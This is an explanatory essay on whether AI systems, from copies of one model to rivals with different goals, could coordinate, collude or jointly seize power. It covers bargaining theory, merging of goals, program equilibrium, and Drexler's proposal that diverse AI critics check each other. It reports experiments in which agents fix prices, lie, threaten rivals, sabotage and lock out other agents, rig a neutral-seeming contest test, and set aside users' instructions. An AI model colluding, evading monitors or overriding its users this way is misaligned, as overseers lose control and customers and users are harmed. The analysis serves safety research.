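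Even exact copies of a person might not find it easy to act together. If a million copies of one brilliant scientist woke up working for different governments and companies, many would probably side with the people around them, and those who wanted to join forces would still have to find each other and agree on a plan. One reply is that capable agents would see how much they could gain from coordinating and would look for ways to do it. Another is that copies reason alike, so each can expect the others to cooperate if it does. This second argument is strongest when the copies face the same choice, which a copy working for a landlord and a copy working for the tenant do not. A takeover may also need less unity than people assume. The Spanish conquerors of Mexico and Peru fought battles against each other in the same years that they overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires.

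### Identical minds make the same mistakes

If a hundred people guess the weight of an ox, their average is often very accurate because some guess too high and others too low. Copies of one model are less useful in this way because they tend to be wrong about the same things. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had groups of AI agents bet on which of two answers to a question was true. They then calculated how many fully independent forecasters each group was worth:

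N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents always go wrong together. Ten copies of a small model had a correlation of about 0.70, which made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies hardly helps, because at that correlation the result of the formula cannot exceed 1/0.70, or about 1.43. In the experiment, groups of 5 to 40 agents answered 66% to 70% of the questions correctly, and a single agent answered 70% correctly.

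Part of the correlation came from training the models to give answers more like the ones people prefer. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Giving the agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44. Between models from different families, it was 0.40. These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because the questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions.

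Mixing different models only partly prevents shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. If that pattern continues, the most accurate models will also make the most similar mistakes.

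When copies check each other's work, they will often miss errors they would have made themselves. This weakens the monitoring that Marris and Mueller relied on to stop errors from accumulating. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they used one model to mark the answers of others. The marking model counted a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it gave less accurate models higher scores than they deserved. This was especially common with models from the same company.

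Shared mistakes matter less when a group's members can work on separate parts of a job. Ten copies that each search a different part of a program for security flaws can cover ten times as much of it as one copy, although all ten may overlook the same kind of flaw. Genewein and colleagues think today's groups of agents often gain from working in parallel like this. They also think the agents' specialisation is often superficial, for instance when the same general model gets a different prompt for each role. Different prompts alone may not give copies the benefit that human groups get from members with different skills.

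Groups of different models could be more varied than groups of copies, and companies have a commercial reason to build them. Tomašev and colleagues expect many companies to use cheap specialised agents because the most capable model costs too much for most tasks. But the members of a mixed group may come from different developers and work for different owners, so they would be less likely than copies to share aims.

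## Would AIs with different goals join forces?

AIs with different goals might join forces if each expected to gain more from a deal than from competing. People and countries often have the same reason to make deals, yet they still end up in lawsuits and wars. Some researchers think AIs would be better at making deals, because they could inspect one another's programs or merge into a single AI. Today's models can't do either reliably, but they may be able to cooperate in simpler ways, for example by keeping prices high for as long as their rivals do.

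### Why rivals miss deals that both would prefer

War destroys things that both sides would like to keep, so some settlement should be better for both than fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) shows this with a simple model. Two sides, A and B, dispute something worth 1 in total, such as a territory or, if they are AIs, a stock of computing power. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p. Whichever side wins, A loses c_A and B loses c_B in the fighting. Fighting is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B, so both prefer any split that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B.

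Suppose two AIs, A and B, could either fight over resources worth 1 in total or split them. A would win a fight with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A can therefore expect 0.6 from a fight and B can expect 0.2, so any split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both than fighting.

This range can vanish when the two sides disagree about who is stronger. If A believes it would win with probability 0.9, it will refuse anything below 0.8. If B thinks A's chance is only 0.5, B expects 0.4 from a fight and won't let A have more than 0.6, so no split satisfies both. This happens whenever the two estimates of A's chances differ by more than the combined losses from fighting. Here the estimates differ by 0.4 and the combined losses are 0.2.

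The two sides could compare what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its strength, and Japan could not explain its plan of attack without spoiling it. AIs might find it easier to prove some of their abilities to each other. But an AI planning a cyberattack would still have Japan's problem, because revealing the security flaw it planned to use would let the other side fix it.

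Even if both sides agree about who is stronger, they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, which is called a commitment problem. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.5 today and will be 0.9 next year. Fighting now is worth 0.4 to B, which is its 0.5 chance of winning minus the 0.1 it would lose by fighting. Next year fighting will be worth nothing to B (0.1 − 0.1), so A will be able to demand everything. To try to avoid a war now, A would promise to keep taking only half, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger. B may therefore attack while it still can. Fearon thought a similar fear, about Russia's growing army, made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914. AIs whose abilities grew at different speeds could be in the same position.

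Concessions can create the problem too. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands, partly because the Finns expected him to use the advantage to press for more. An AI that gives up computing power similarly makes its rival stronger in the next negotiation.

A and B could also avoid the damage of a war by drawing lots, with the odds set to match each side's chance of winning it. But if A lost the draw, it would still be the stronger side and could attack anyway. Powell (2006) argued that disputes over things that can't be divided are really commitment problems too.

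### Would smarter bargainers do better?

Greater intelligence would help AIs find deals, but it might not help them agree on which one to choose. In the first example, A would like a share of 0.79 and B would like A to have 0.61, and both splits are better than fighting. According to *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies such conflicts, even superintelligent agents could fail to agree. An AI that accepts any offer is easy to exploit, so developers or training might produce AIs that refuse offers they consider unfair. If B considers an equal split fair, it will offer A 0.5, and A would rather fight than accept that.

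People also learn different ideas of fairness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or rejects the proposal, leaving both with nothing. Average offers by Western university students are usually between 42% and 48%. In a study of fifteen small-scale societies that the Center on Long-Term Risk cites, average offers ranged from 25% to 57%. AIs trained separately by different companies might differ in a similar way. They could try to agree on a rule for dividing things, but every rule favours one side, so they could fail to agree on the rule for the same reason.

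Some AIs might reason their way to a compromise they could all accept, but training may not produce such AIs. A failure to compromise would not necessarily be good for people. The Center on Long-Term Risk mainly worries that powerful AIs will fail to reach agreement and fight a war that kills everyone.

### Merging two goals into one

Dai described a more radical remedy in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), which researchers had been discussing for at least ten years. Two AIs could merge into one agent that pursued a combination of their goals. Suppose each has a utility function, which is a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. The merged agent would try to get the highest value of

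U = w·U_A + (1 − w)·U_B

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. To carry out the merger, the AIs would have to show each other their real goals, agree on w, build a successor with the combined goal, check that it really had that goal, and hand over everything they controlled. A and B would then no longer exist as separate agents, so neither could break the deal. That would remove the commitment problem.

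Suppose each AI's score is the square root of the share of resources spent on its goal, so each additional amount helps less. If w is 0.6, the merged agent does best by spending 69% of the resources on A's goal and 31% on B's. Both AIs then score higher than they could expect to by fighting at the odds of 0.7 used earlier.

If each additional unit of resources helps a goal as much as the last, the merged agent instead puts all its resources into whichever goal gives the larger weighted gain. The AIs would have to foresee this when they chose the weight, and their negotiation over the weight can fail. Handing over resources is also risky, because the AI that does so first depends on the other to follow.

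If mergers did work, they could leave people with less protection. Hanson suggested that people might live among far more capable machines much as retirees live in a foreign country, safe as long as the machines used the same laws with people as with each other. Dai objected that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace. Dai added that an AI that lets people switch it off could hardly merge with one that does not. Competition might then favour the AIs that people control least.

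### Programs that read each other

AIs might also be able to make binding deals without merging. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses the prisoner's dilemma to show how this could work for computer programs that can read each other's code. In this game, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bill has a blue cap but would prefer a red one, and Rose has a red cap but would prefer a blue one. Each would rather have both caps than one, and either cap than none. They decide at the same time whether to give their cap to the other. Each is better off keeping their cap whatever the other does, so both keep their caps, even though both would have preferred to swap.

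Now suppose that Bill and Rose each write a program to make the choice, and that each program can read the other before it decides. Bill's program gives the cap away if Rose's program is identical to it, and otherwise keeps the cap. The table shows what Rose can get.

| Rose's program | What Bill's program does | What Rose ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| The same as Bill's | Gives the blue cap | The blue cap, which she wanted |
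| Always keep | Keeps the blue cap | Her own red cap |
| Always give | Keeps the blue cap | No cap |

Rose does best by submitting the same program as Bill, and Bill does best by leaving his as it is. They swap caps without having to trust each other, even if they will never meet again. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits Howard with introducing the idea in 1988.

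Tennenholtz also proved a more general result for any number of players. Each player submits a program that does its part of a joint plan if all the programs match and punishes any player whose program is different. These programs can sustain any plan that gives each player at least as much as that player could secure if all the others tried to minimize that player's payoff. Many plans meet that condition, including very unequal ones, so the players still have to agree on one. They can also stay where they began, because if both programs always keep the cap, neither player gains by changing theirs.

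Comparing programs letter by letter is fragile, because one extra space in Rose's program would stop the swap. Researchers have since designed programs that try to predict or prove what the other program will do, so that programs written in different ways can cooperate. For AIs to cooperate this way, each would need to see the program the other was actually running and understand it well enough to predict its choices.

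### What sellers can do without a binding deal

AIs that deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes cooperate without reading each other's programs. Economists have studied this kind of cooperation most closely among companies that keep prices high without an explicit agreement. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, sets out the conditions under which this can happen.

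Suppose n equal sellers all charge the same high price and share a profit of π in each period. The discount factor δ (delta) is the value today of one dollar that arrives a period later. A seller that keeps to the high price earns π/n in every period, which is worth π/(n(1 − δ)) today. A seller that charges slightly less than the others takes the whole π once. The others then start a price war, and nobody makes a profit again. Keeping the price high is at least as good as cheating if

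δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

At a discount factor of 0.95 a year, with prices that change once a year, the limit is 20 sellers. If 20 sellers share $1 million a year, each receives $50,000 a year. That income is worth $1 million today, the same amount a cheat would take in the first year. With 21 sellers, cheating would pay better.

If sellers can change their prices every day, a cheat gets only one day's profit, or about $2,700, before the others respond. The daily discount factor is 0.95^(1/365), or about 0.99986, so the limit rises to about 7,100 sellers. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2017) warns that algorithms could make collusion more likely by making markets more transparent and interactions more frequent.

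The figure of 7,100 is an upper limit, because it assumes that every seller sees cheating immediately. When a seller loses customers, it often can't tell whether a rival has cut its price or people are buying less. Cheats can blame bad luck if the other sellers never respond to a bad week, but responding to every bad week would start price wars even when no one had cheated.

Faster reactions can even make this worse. *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) models two firms that make the same product and see only a market price, which also moves at random. When the firms can react very quickly, they have to judge each other on very little evidence, and they start so many price wars by mistake that collusion gains them nothing. A real cartel of companies making lysine, an amino acid, had similar trouble. They first tried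 to keep to a target price, but when the price fell they couldn't establish who was producing too much. They succeeded after their trade association began to collect output figures from each company every month, and companies that had sold too much had to buy from those that had sold too little.

Also, the calculation shows only that sellers could keep colluding once they had started, not that they would start. But in experiments with simulated markets, AI agents built on language models have sometimes started to collude.

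A plot to seize power would be harder to hold together in this way, because it might happen only once. Fearon compared the problem to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of future retaliation doesn't protect either of them, because the one who is shot won't be alive to carry it out. AIs that took power together would also worry about what their partners might do next. The cartel calculation is therefore better evidence about markets, and about agents that work together for a long time, than about a takeover.

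### What today's models lack

Current AI models do not have explicit utility functions that two of them could combine. Nobody can identify which weights contain a language model's goals, if it has stable goals at all. Two models could perhaps train a successor on a mixture of their judgements, but they would have no reliable way to check what it had learned.

AIs with different goals also can't reliably verify each other's intentions. Even if a model obtained another's weights, it would learn very little about the other's intentions from reading them. Copies of one model have an advantage because it is easy to check that two files of weights match, and the program in the cap example requires only a match. But an agent usually can't see which weights another agent is running on, and two agents with the same weights may have different instructions.

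An AI could instead test a rival by running a copy of it in staged situations. But the copy might realise it was being tested and behave well for that reason. Human developers have the same problem with the models they test.

An agent may also gain by reporting a plot. Suppose 20 AIs plan to take control of the world's resources and share them equally. They have a 50% chance of success, and people will shut them all down if they fail, so each can expect 2.5% of the total on average. If people offered an informer more than that, an AI that cared only about its own share would do better to report the plan, and each member would know that the others were tempted too. However, people would also have trouble making a credible promise. Once the plot had collapsed, they would no longer need the informer and might shut it down with the rest.

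Better methods could remove some of these obstacles. Tools that reveal a model's goals would help developers detect a plot, but might also let AIs trust each other. Dai expected the ability to coordinate to be important to an AI's competitiveness. If so, developers who intend no harm might still build AIs that are good at it. But animals that take the benefits of cooperation without contributing often do well in evolution, so the AIs that spread might instead be good at exploiting cooperative partners.

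### Drexler's case against assuming collusion

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that developers can readily prevent collusion between AI systems that answer questions. He rejected the assumption, made by some AI safety researchers, that several superintelligent AIs would collude against people, which would make it pointless to have one AI check another. He published the argument again in 2022 and 2025.

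According to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, the latest version of Drexler's proposal, collusion is easiest between a few similar systems that communicate freely, interact repeatedly and can see what the others do. Sellers that can see each other's prices and change them daily meet most of these conditions. Drexler proposes that developers reverse these conditions by using many systems with different training and opposing tasks, restricting what the systems can send each other, and giving each one separate questions with no memory of earlier ones.

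In a large project, several AI systems might compete to propose plans while others compete to find faults in them. People would choose a plan with the help of AI advisers. Specialised agents would carry it out in small steps, and separate systems would monitor spending and progress and report to people. A proposer that wanted to hide something dangerous in a plan would need every critic to keep quiet, but it couldn't communicate with them, and they would be rewarded for exposing it.

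Drexler claims only that some arrangements of this kind can prevent collusion, so an example of two AIs colluding in some other arrangement doesn't refute his argument. A critic would have to explain why all or nearly all such arrangements would fail.

The most common reply is that people should not expect to outwit systems much more intelligent than themselves. If 20 such systems could all gain by cooperating, they would probably find a way their designers had not thought of. Their goals would not have to be similar. As long as the goals were not exact opposites, two AIs might both prefer an even chance of controlling everything to the risk that people would switch them both off. This would give the AIs a motive to cooperate, but if they couldn't communicate, they would still need a way to agree on a plan and to know that the others would keep to it.

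AIs could also make deals with people. An AI that might lose to a rival has a reason to side with people against that rival, particularly if training has given it some concern for people. Those who expect AIs to unite answer that AIs could predict each other's behaviour much better than people could predict it, so people would have little to offer in a deal. No one knows whether AIs built in different ways could predict each other that well.

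A short alliance between rivals can also do great harm. Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland between them in 1939 and were at war with each other less than two years later.

Adding more systems makes people safer only if a single honest one can stop the plot. Suppose each of ten systems has a 50% chance of being willing to join, independently of the others. If the plot needs all ten, the chance that all are willing is about 0.1%. If any three are enough and the rest can't stop them, the chance that at least three are willing is about 95%, and adding more systems raises it. Drexler's critics and monitors would need to be able to stop a plan, or at least alert people who could.

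A more practical objection is that the required diversity may be hard to get. Companies train their models on much of the same text, and Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Many of today's groups consist of one model in several roles. Their members often keep records of earlier work and communicate over the internet, where restrictions are hard to enforce. Drexler's argument is more convincing for systems that answer one question at a time than for agents that work together for weeks.

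### What each side would have to show

Anyone who expects AIs with different goals to join forces would have to show how they could. Separately developed systems would need to recognise each other as possible partners, agree on what each would get, and stop any member from reporting the plan, using only the communication that developers allow or fail to prevent. Researchers could test parts of this by giving agents from different companies a chance to profit together at their users' expense, offering a reward for reporting the scheme, and checking whether more capable models are more likely to stay silent.

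Those who think diverse systems would keep each other in check would need to go beyond showing that a safe arrangement is possible. They would have to build a group that does valuable work, let other researchers try hard to make its members collude, and repeat the test as the models improve. They would also have to show that companies would use such a group, since a group of copies of one model may be cheaper to build and easier to manage.

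## How well do groups of AI agents work together in experiments?

Groups of AI agents work well together on jobs that divide into separate parts, such as searching many programs for security flaws. On jobs where each step depends on the last, a group often does worse than one agent. Newer models cooperate better than older ones. In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 agents solved one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. But agents in experiments have also fixed prices, kept decisive facts to themselves and sabotaged one another's work.

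### Why more agents help with some jobs and not others

Early groups of agents often failed because they were badly organised. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) examined five systems for running groups of language models on 150 tasks. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review that summarises the study, human experts found 14 ways the groups failed. Agents ignored their roles, repeated finished work, forgot earlier steps or checked results badly. Giving them clearer roles did not solve the problem. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives larger figures for the study (more than 1,600 runs of seven systems) and quotes its warning that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically if the organization structure is flawed". Today's models are much better than the ones in the study, so it is mainly useful as history.

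In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google and MIT ran a more controlled comparison. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, alone and in small teams, for 260 combinations in all. In some teams, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In others, they talked to each other, followed instructions from an orchestrator, or did both. Each team had roughly the same total computing budget as a single agent. The table shows how much better or worse the teams did relative to the single agent's score.

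| Task | Single agent's score | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Tasks on a computer's command line | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

On average, the teams scored 0.3% lower than the single agents. They did best at financial analysis because one agent could read the news while a second read a company's official filings and a third looked at its operations. Making a stone wall in Minecraft takes three steps: look up the recipe, put the stone in place, and craft the wall. When a team did it, one agent looked up the recipe, which takes no time, and another checked the supplies, which every agent could already see, so only the third did anything useful.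 The messages between them used up tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that a single agent would have spent on the task.

Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less room for improvement. This threshold is a rough guide, and the office tasks were an exception. The statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in scores, though it correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of the cases held back for testing. The results also depend on the fixed budget. A developer with more money could give each extra agent its own budget, and communication would then hurt teams' performance less.

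*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adapts a standard formula from computer engineering to show how much faster a group can finish a job:

S = 1 / ((1 − F) + F/(N × E))

Here S is how many times faster the group is than one agent, F is the share of the work that agents can do side by side, N is the number of agents, and E is the share of their effort left after coordination. Suppose several agents review a large program, with F and E both at 0.8. Four agents finish 2.2 times as fast as one, and 16 agents finish 3.8 times as fast. Even a million agents could not finish more than five times as fast, because a fifth of the work has to happen in order. If agents could do only a fifth of the work side by side, the limit would be 1.25 times as fast. If coordination took 80% of everyone's effort, four agents would take longer than one.

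Dividing a job among several agents also saves memory. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* gives the example of five independent subtasks. A single agent that does them in a row still has the material from the first four in its working memory when it reaches the fifth, while five separate agents each hold only what they need.

### Searching for security flaws

A group can easily divide up a search for security flaws. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and all of them had the same instructions and could post on a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. Anthropic compared this with its usual method, in which each agent searches an assigned section of code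 without contact with the others.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21. These counts overstate the benefit of coordination, because the group used 27 million tokens and the separate agents used 6.5 million. Per million tokens, the group found about ten flaws and the separate agents found about three. Anthropic had told the separate agents to look in the core code, and roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside it. If only flaws in the core code count, the group found about five per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable.

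The group was still useful, because only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. Its members could search wherever they expected to find the most flaws, and they built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The group was still finding new flaws at a steady rate late in the run. When Anthropic used Opus 4.8 instead, the group found only 41 flaws, which suggests that the skill of the individual agents mattered a lot.

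Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, thinks coordination would help more in a real cyberattack than it did in Anthropic's experiment. Many agents working at once can do more before the defenders respond, and an agent that finds one weakness can tell others what to look for. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, since nobody was defending the software.

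### Building something together

In a large software project, one agent's mistake can break everybody else's work, whereas an agent that overlooks a security flaw doesn't spoil the other agents' findings. Anthropic tested groups of 10 to 80 agents on such a project by giving them 12 hours to build a fantasy game for web browsers. Some groups could organise themselves as they liked, some had prescribed teams such as programmers and play testers, and some had an agent as chief executive. How the groups were organised made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing controls and a speed that did not suit human players.

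How the agents worked together depended greatly on the model they ran on. In groups of 80, agents running on the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by keeping to their own files and hardly working together. Only agents running on Sonnet 5, the newest model in this experiment, both shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

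The software company Cursor had a similar experience when it set a large group of agents to build a web browser from scratch. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin calls the result a successful proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software".

Groups do better when they have an exact target and can test their progress. In *Agensh*, a Microsoft Research paper, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) asked agents to recreate large existing programs in six hours without internet access. With no orchestrator, each agent chose a piece of the job, told the others, did the work, tested it and added it to the shared program. On the five hardest programs in a standard test, a single agent's version passed 19% of the checks on average, and a version by 128 agents passed 29%. For pandoc, a program that converts documents from one format to another, one agent reached 34%, 128 agents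 reached 51% and 1,024 agents reached only 55%.

All the agents had the same instructions, but the larger groups developed some organisation. With 128 agents, some began to choose reviewers by their experience and to ask others to combine pieces of code. With 1,024, several specialised in combining code, and an agent that needed help would contact a few of them and use the first to answer. Other agents could take over when one failed. In one project, several agents approved a change, then withdrew their approval when another agent found a case in which it did not work. The agent that wrote the change then fixed the problem. Such checks can still miss mistakes that all the copies share.

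### How large should a team be?

A hundred agents may do better in ten small teams than in one large team. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 tasks, ranging from speeding up programs to writing mathematical proofs. The agents worked for 12 hours, a program scored their solutions, and only the best solution counted. Members of a team shared a forum but had no assigned roles.

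Ten teams of ten beat a single team of 100 by between 8% and 30% on all four tasks where the researchers tried both. On all four, a single team scored lower with 100 agents than with 64. Ten teams of ten also beat 100 agents working alone on 10 of the 12 tasks. Their advantage was largest where lone agents rarely succeeded. On one mathematical task, the best of 100 lone agents scored 19 out of 100 and the best of ten teams scored 55.

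Small teams did well because they combined the benefits of working together with the benefits of several independent attempts. If one attempt has an average score of μ (mu) and a standard deviation of σ (sigma), which measures how much scores vary, then the best of N attempts should score about

μ + σ × a

where a is about 1.5 for ten attempts and 2.5 for a hundred. In one task, which involved classifying items in a network, lone agents averaged 52 with a standard deviation of 12. Teams of ten averaged 79 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The best of 100 lone agents should therefore score about 82, and the best of ten teams about 92. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it gains nothing from luck. The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which they often did not, and on three of the 12 tasks it wrongly predicted that the teams would lose.

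Sharing information also helped in this experiment. On the network task, an average team of ten scored 79 while the best of ten lone agents scored 69, even though both used ten agents for the same time. Eight of the 12 tasks showed the same pattern. Adding a manager to assign the work made teams worse, but in Kim, Gu and colleagues' study, teams with an orchestrator did best on financial analysis. The value of a manager therefore probably depends on how obvious it is how to divide the work.

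Large groups may do badly on such tasks because their members settle on one approach too early. That would matter less when they recreate a big program, since hundreds of agents can each work on a different feature. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports another case in which larger teams kept improving. In Anthropic's published tests with Claude Opus 5.5, scores on 24-hour tasks rose as teams grew from one agent to a hundred, but each extra agent added less than the one before.

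*Avalon-M1* also states that the benefit of coordination shrinks as single agents get better. Wang and colleagues found this on tasks that were easy for a stronger model, because a single agent already scored close to the maximum. Teams still helped a great deal on tasks that were hard for that model. As models improve, groups may therefore have an advantage on fewer easy tasks but become useful for harder ones.

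Large groups are also expensive. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that teams beat single agents but cost much more. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), groups building apps used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight members, and coordination took more and more tokens in larger groups. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* points out more broadly that charts of the ever longer tasks AI agents can do leave out the price of the work.

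But a group of cheap agents can sometimes replace a few expensive ones. Wang and colleagues could run several teams of agents on a small model with 27 billion parameters for the price of five agents on GPT-5.6-sol, a leading OpenAI model. The small model's teams did better on four of eight tasks. People without access to the best models might therefore make up part of the difference by running more agents, at least where a program can pick out the best result.

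### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

The most impressive achievement of a group of AI agents so far is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Agents found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them, and the successful group had around 10,000 agents working at once. Writing the proof in a form that a computer could check took another 17 hours.

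While working on the problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. One agent writing 100 tokens a second would need 41 years to write that much. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, OpenAI said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.

Mathematics research suits groups of agents because they can try many approaches at once, and a failed approach doesn't harm the others. When one agent proves a useful step, the rest can build on it. OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate with each other, and gave the groups different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others tried to prove that they sometimes don't.

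However, people did an important part of the coordination. About 100 agents spent some 50 hours solving a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the new result. Later, the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on, including to the group that found the proof. The staff also switched the agents to a better version of the model partway through.

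*Avalon-M1* points out that OpenAI did not try the problem with a single agent, so no one knows how much of the success came from coordination and how much from the new model. Credit is also in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on a closely related problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and had put drafts into Codex. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw this work before the two published it, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products improved its models. If that happened, some of the insight may have come from people. The run still shows that a group of this size can stay coordinated and do valuable research for several days.

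### Sharing what they know

In experiments, copies of an AI agent often leave out facts that matter, even though they can send each other everything they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option. Each agent also knew something the others did not, and combining these facts made the better option obvious. Psychologists have used the same test on people, who tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

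Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models understood the evidence when they had it. The groups went wrong because agents either did not mention what only they knew or gave way once the others seemed to agree, so faster communication would not have helped.

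Agents can also trust each other too much. In another test, an agent relied on reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied and would eventually contradict the honest agents. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still made the right choice about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Teaching agents to be more suspicious would help but would also make a group less likely to believe the one member who knows something important.

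Copies also make the same choices when different ones would work better. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them each created a separate version of the code and gave it the same name. In a test with a shared queue for computing jobs, agents with no other way to coordinate all tried to get ahead by sending requests over and over. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

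Bad behaviour may also spread through a group. Anderson reports that Shen and colleagues found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did on its own. This comparison measures the effect of the whole organisation, so the difference may come from agents' roles and orders as well as their peers' example. Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how misaligned ideas pass between agents and found the risk easy to reduce for now. Anderson suspects this is partly because researchers find it hard to invent the kind of idea that would spread in a real group. In July 2026, for example, some OpenAI agents gave their peers' actions as a reason to continue a real cyberattack.

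### Fixing prices

AI agents that compete as sellers can start to collude with very little encouragement. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold goods they all bought at the same wholesale price. Each had instructions to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

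Anthropic then removed every direct channel. The agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public list of each seller's prices. This fits the economic theory of cartels, but equal prices alone do not prove collusion, since sellers with equal costs may also charge the same price when they compete hard. A large markup over the wholesale price would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic does not report the markup. The explicit agreement in the private channel is much clearer evidence of collusion.

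Training can make collusion more or less likely. Anderson describes how Claude models behaved in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run competing vending machine businesses. After Anthropic had trained them to run businesses and resist hostile agents, the models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. When Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Developers may be tempted to keep such training, because an agent that others can easily exploit is of little use in business.

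Similar agents sometimes fail to collude, even when they can talk to each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered every agent's score.

### Conflicting instructions

Copies of one model may work against each other if their users want different things. Anthropic told three copies to rewrite the same program, but assigned each copy a different programming language. The copies started with no information about each other. They had four hours, and Anthropic repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

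All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the computer and disguised their own code so the others would leave it alone. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent winning by force or with no settlement at all. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of these one agent first locked the others out, then let them back in. In successful runs, the agents realised the others had different orders, apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked a person to decide.

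In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents instead held a contest and agreed to keep the version that ran best. The agent programming in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the losers gave up the work their users had asked for. This was better than sabotage, but the agents had decided among themselves whose instructions to ignore. Agents that get better at resolving conflicts can therefore leave people with less control over the result.

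### Do AI agents coordinate better than people?

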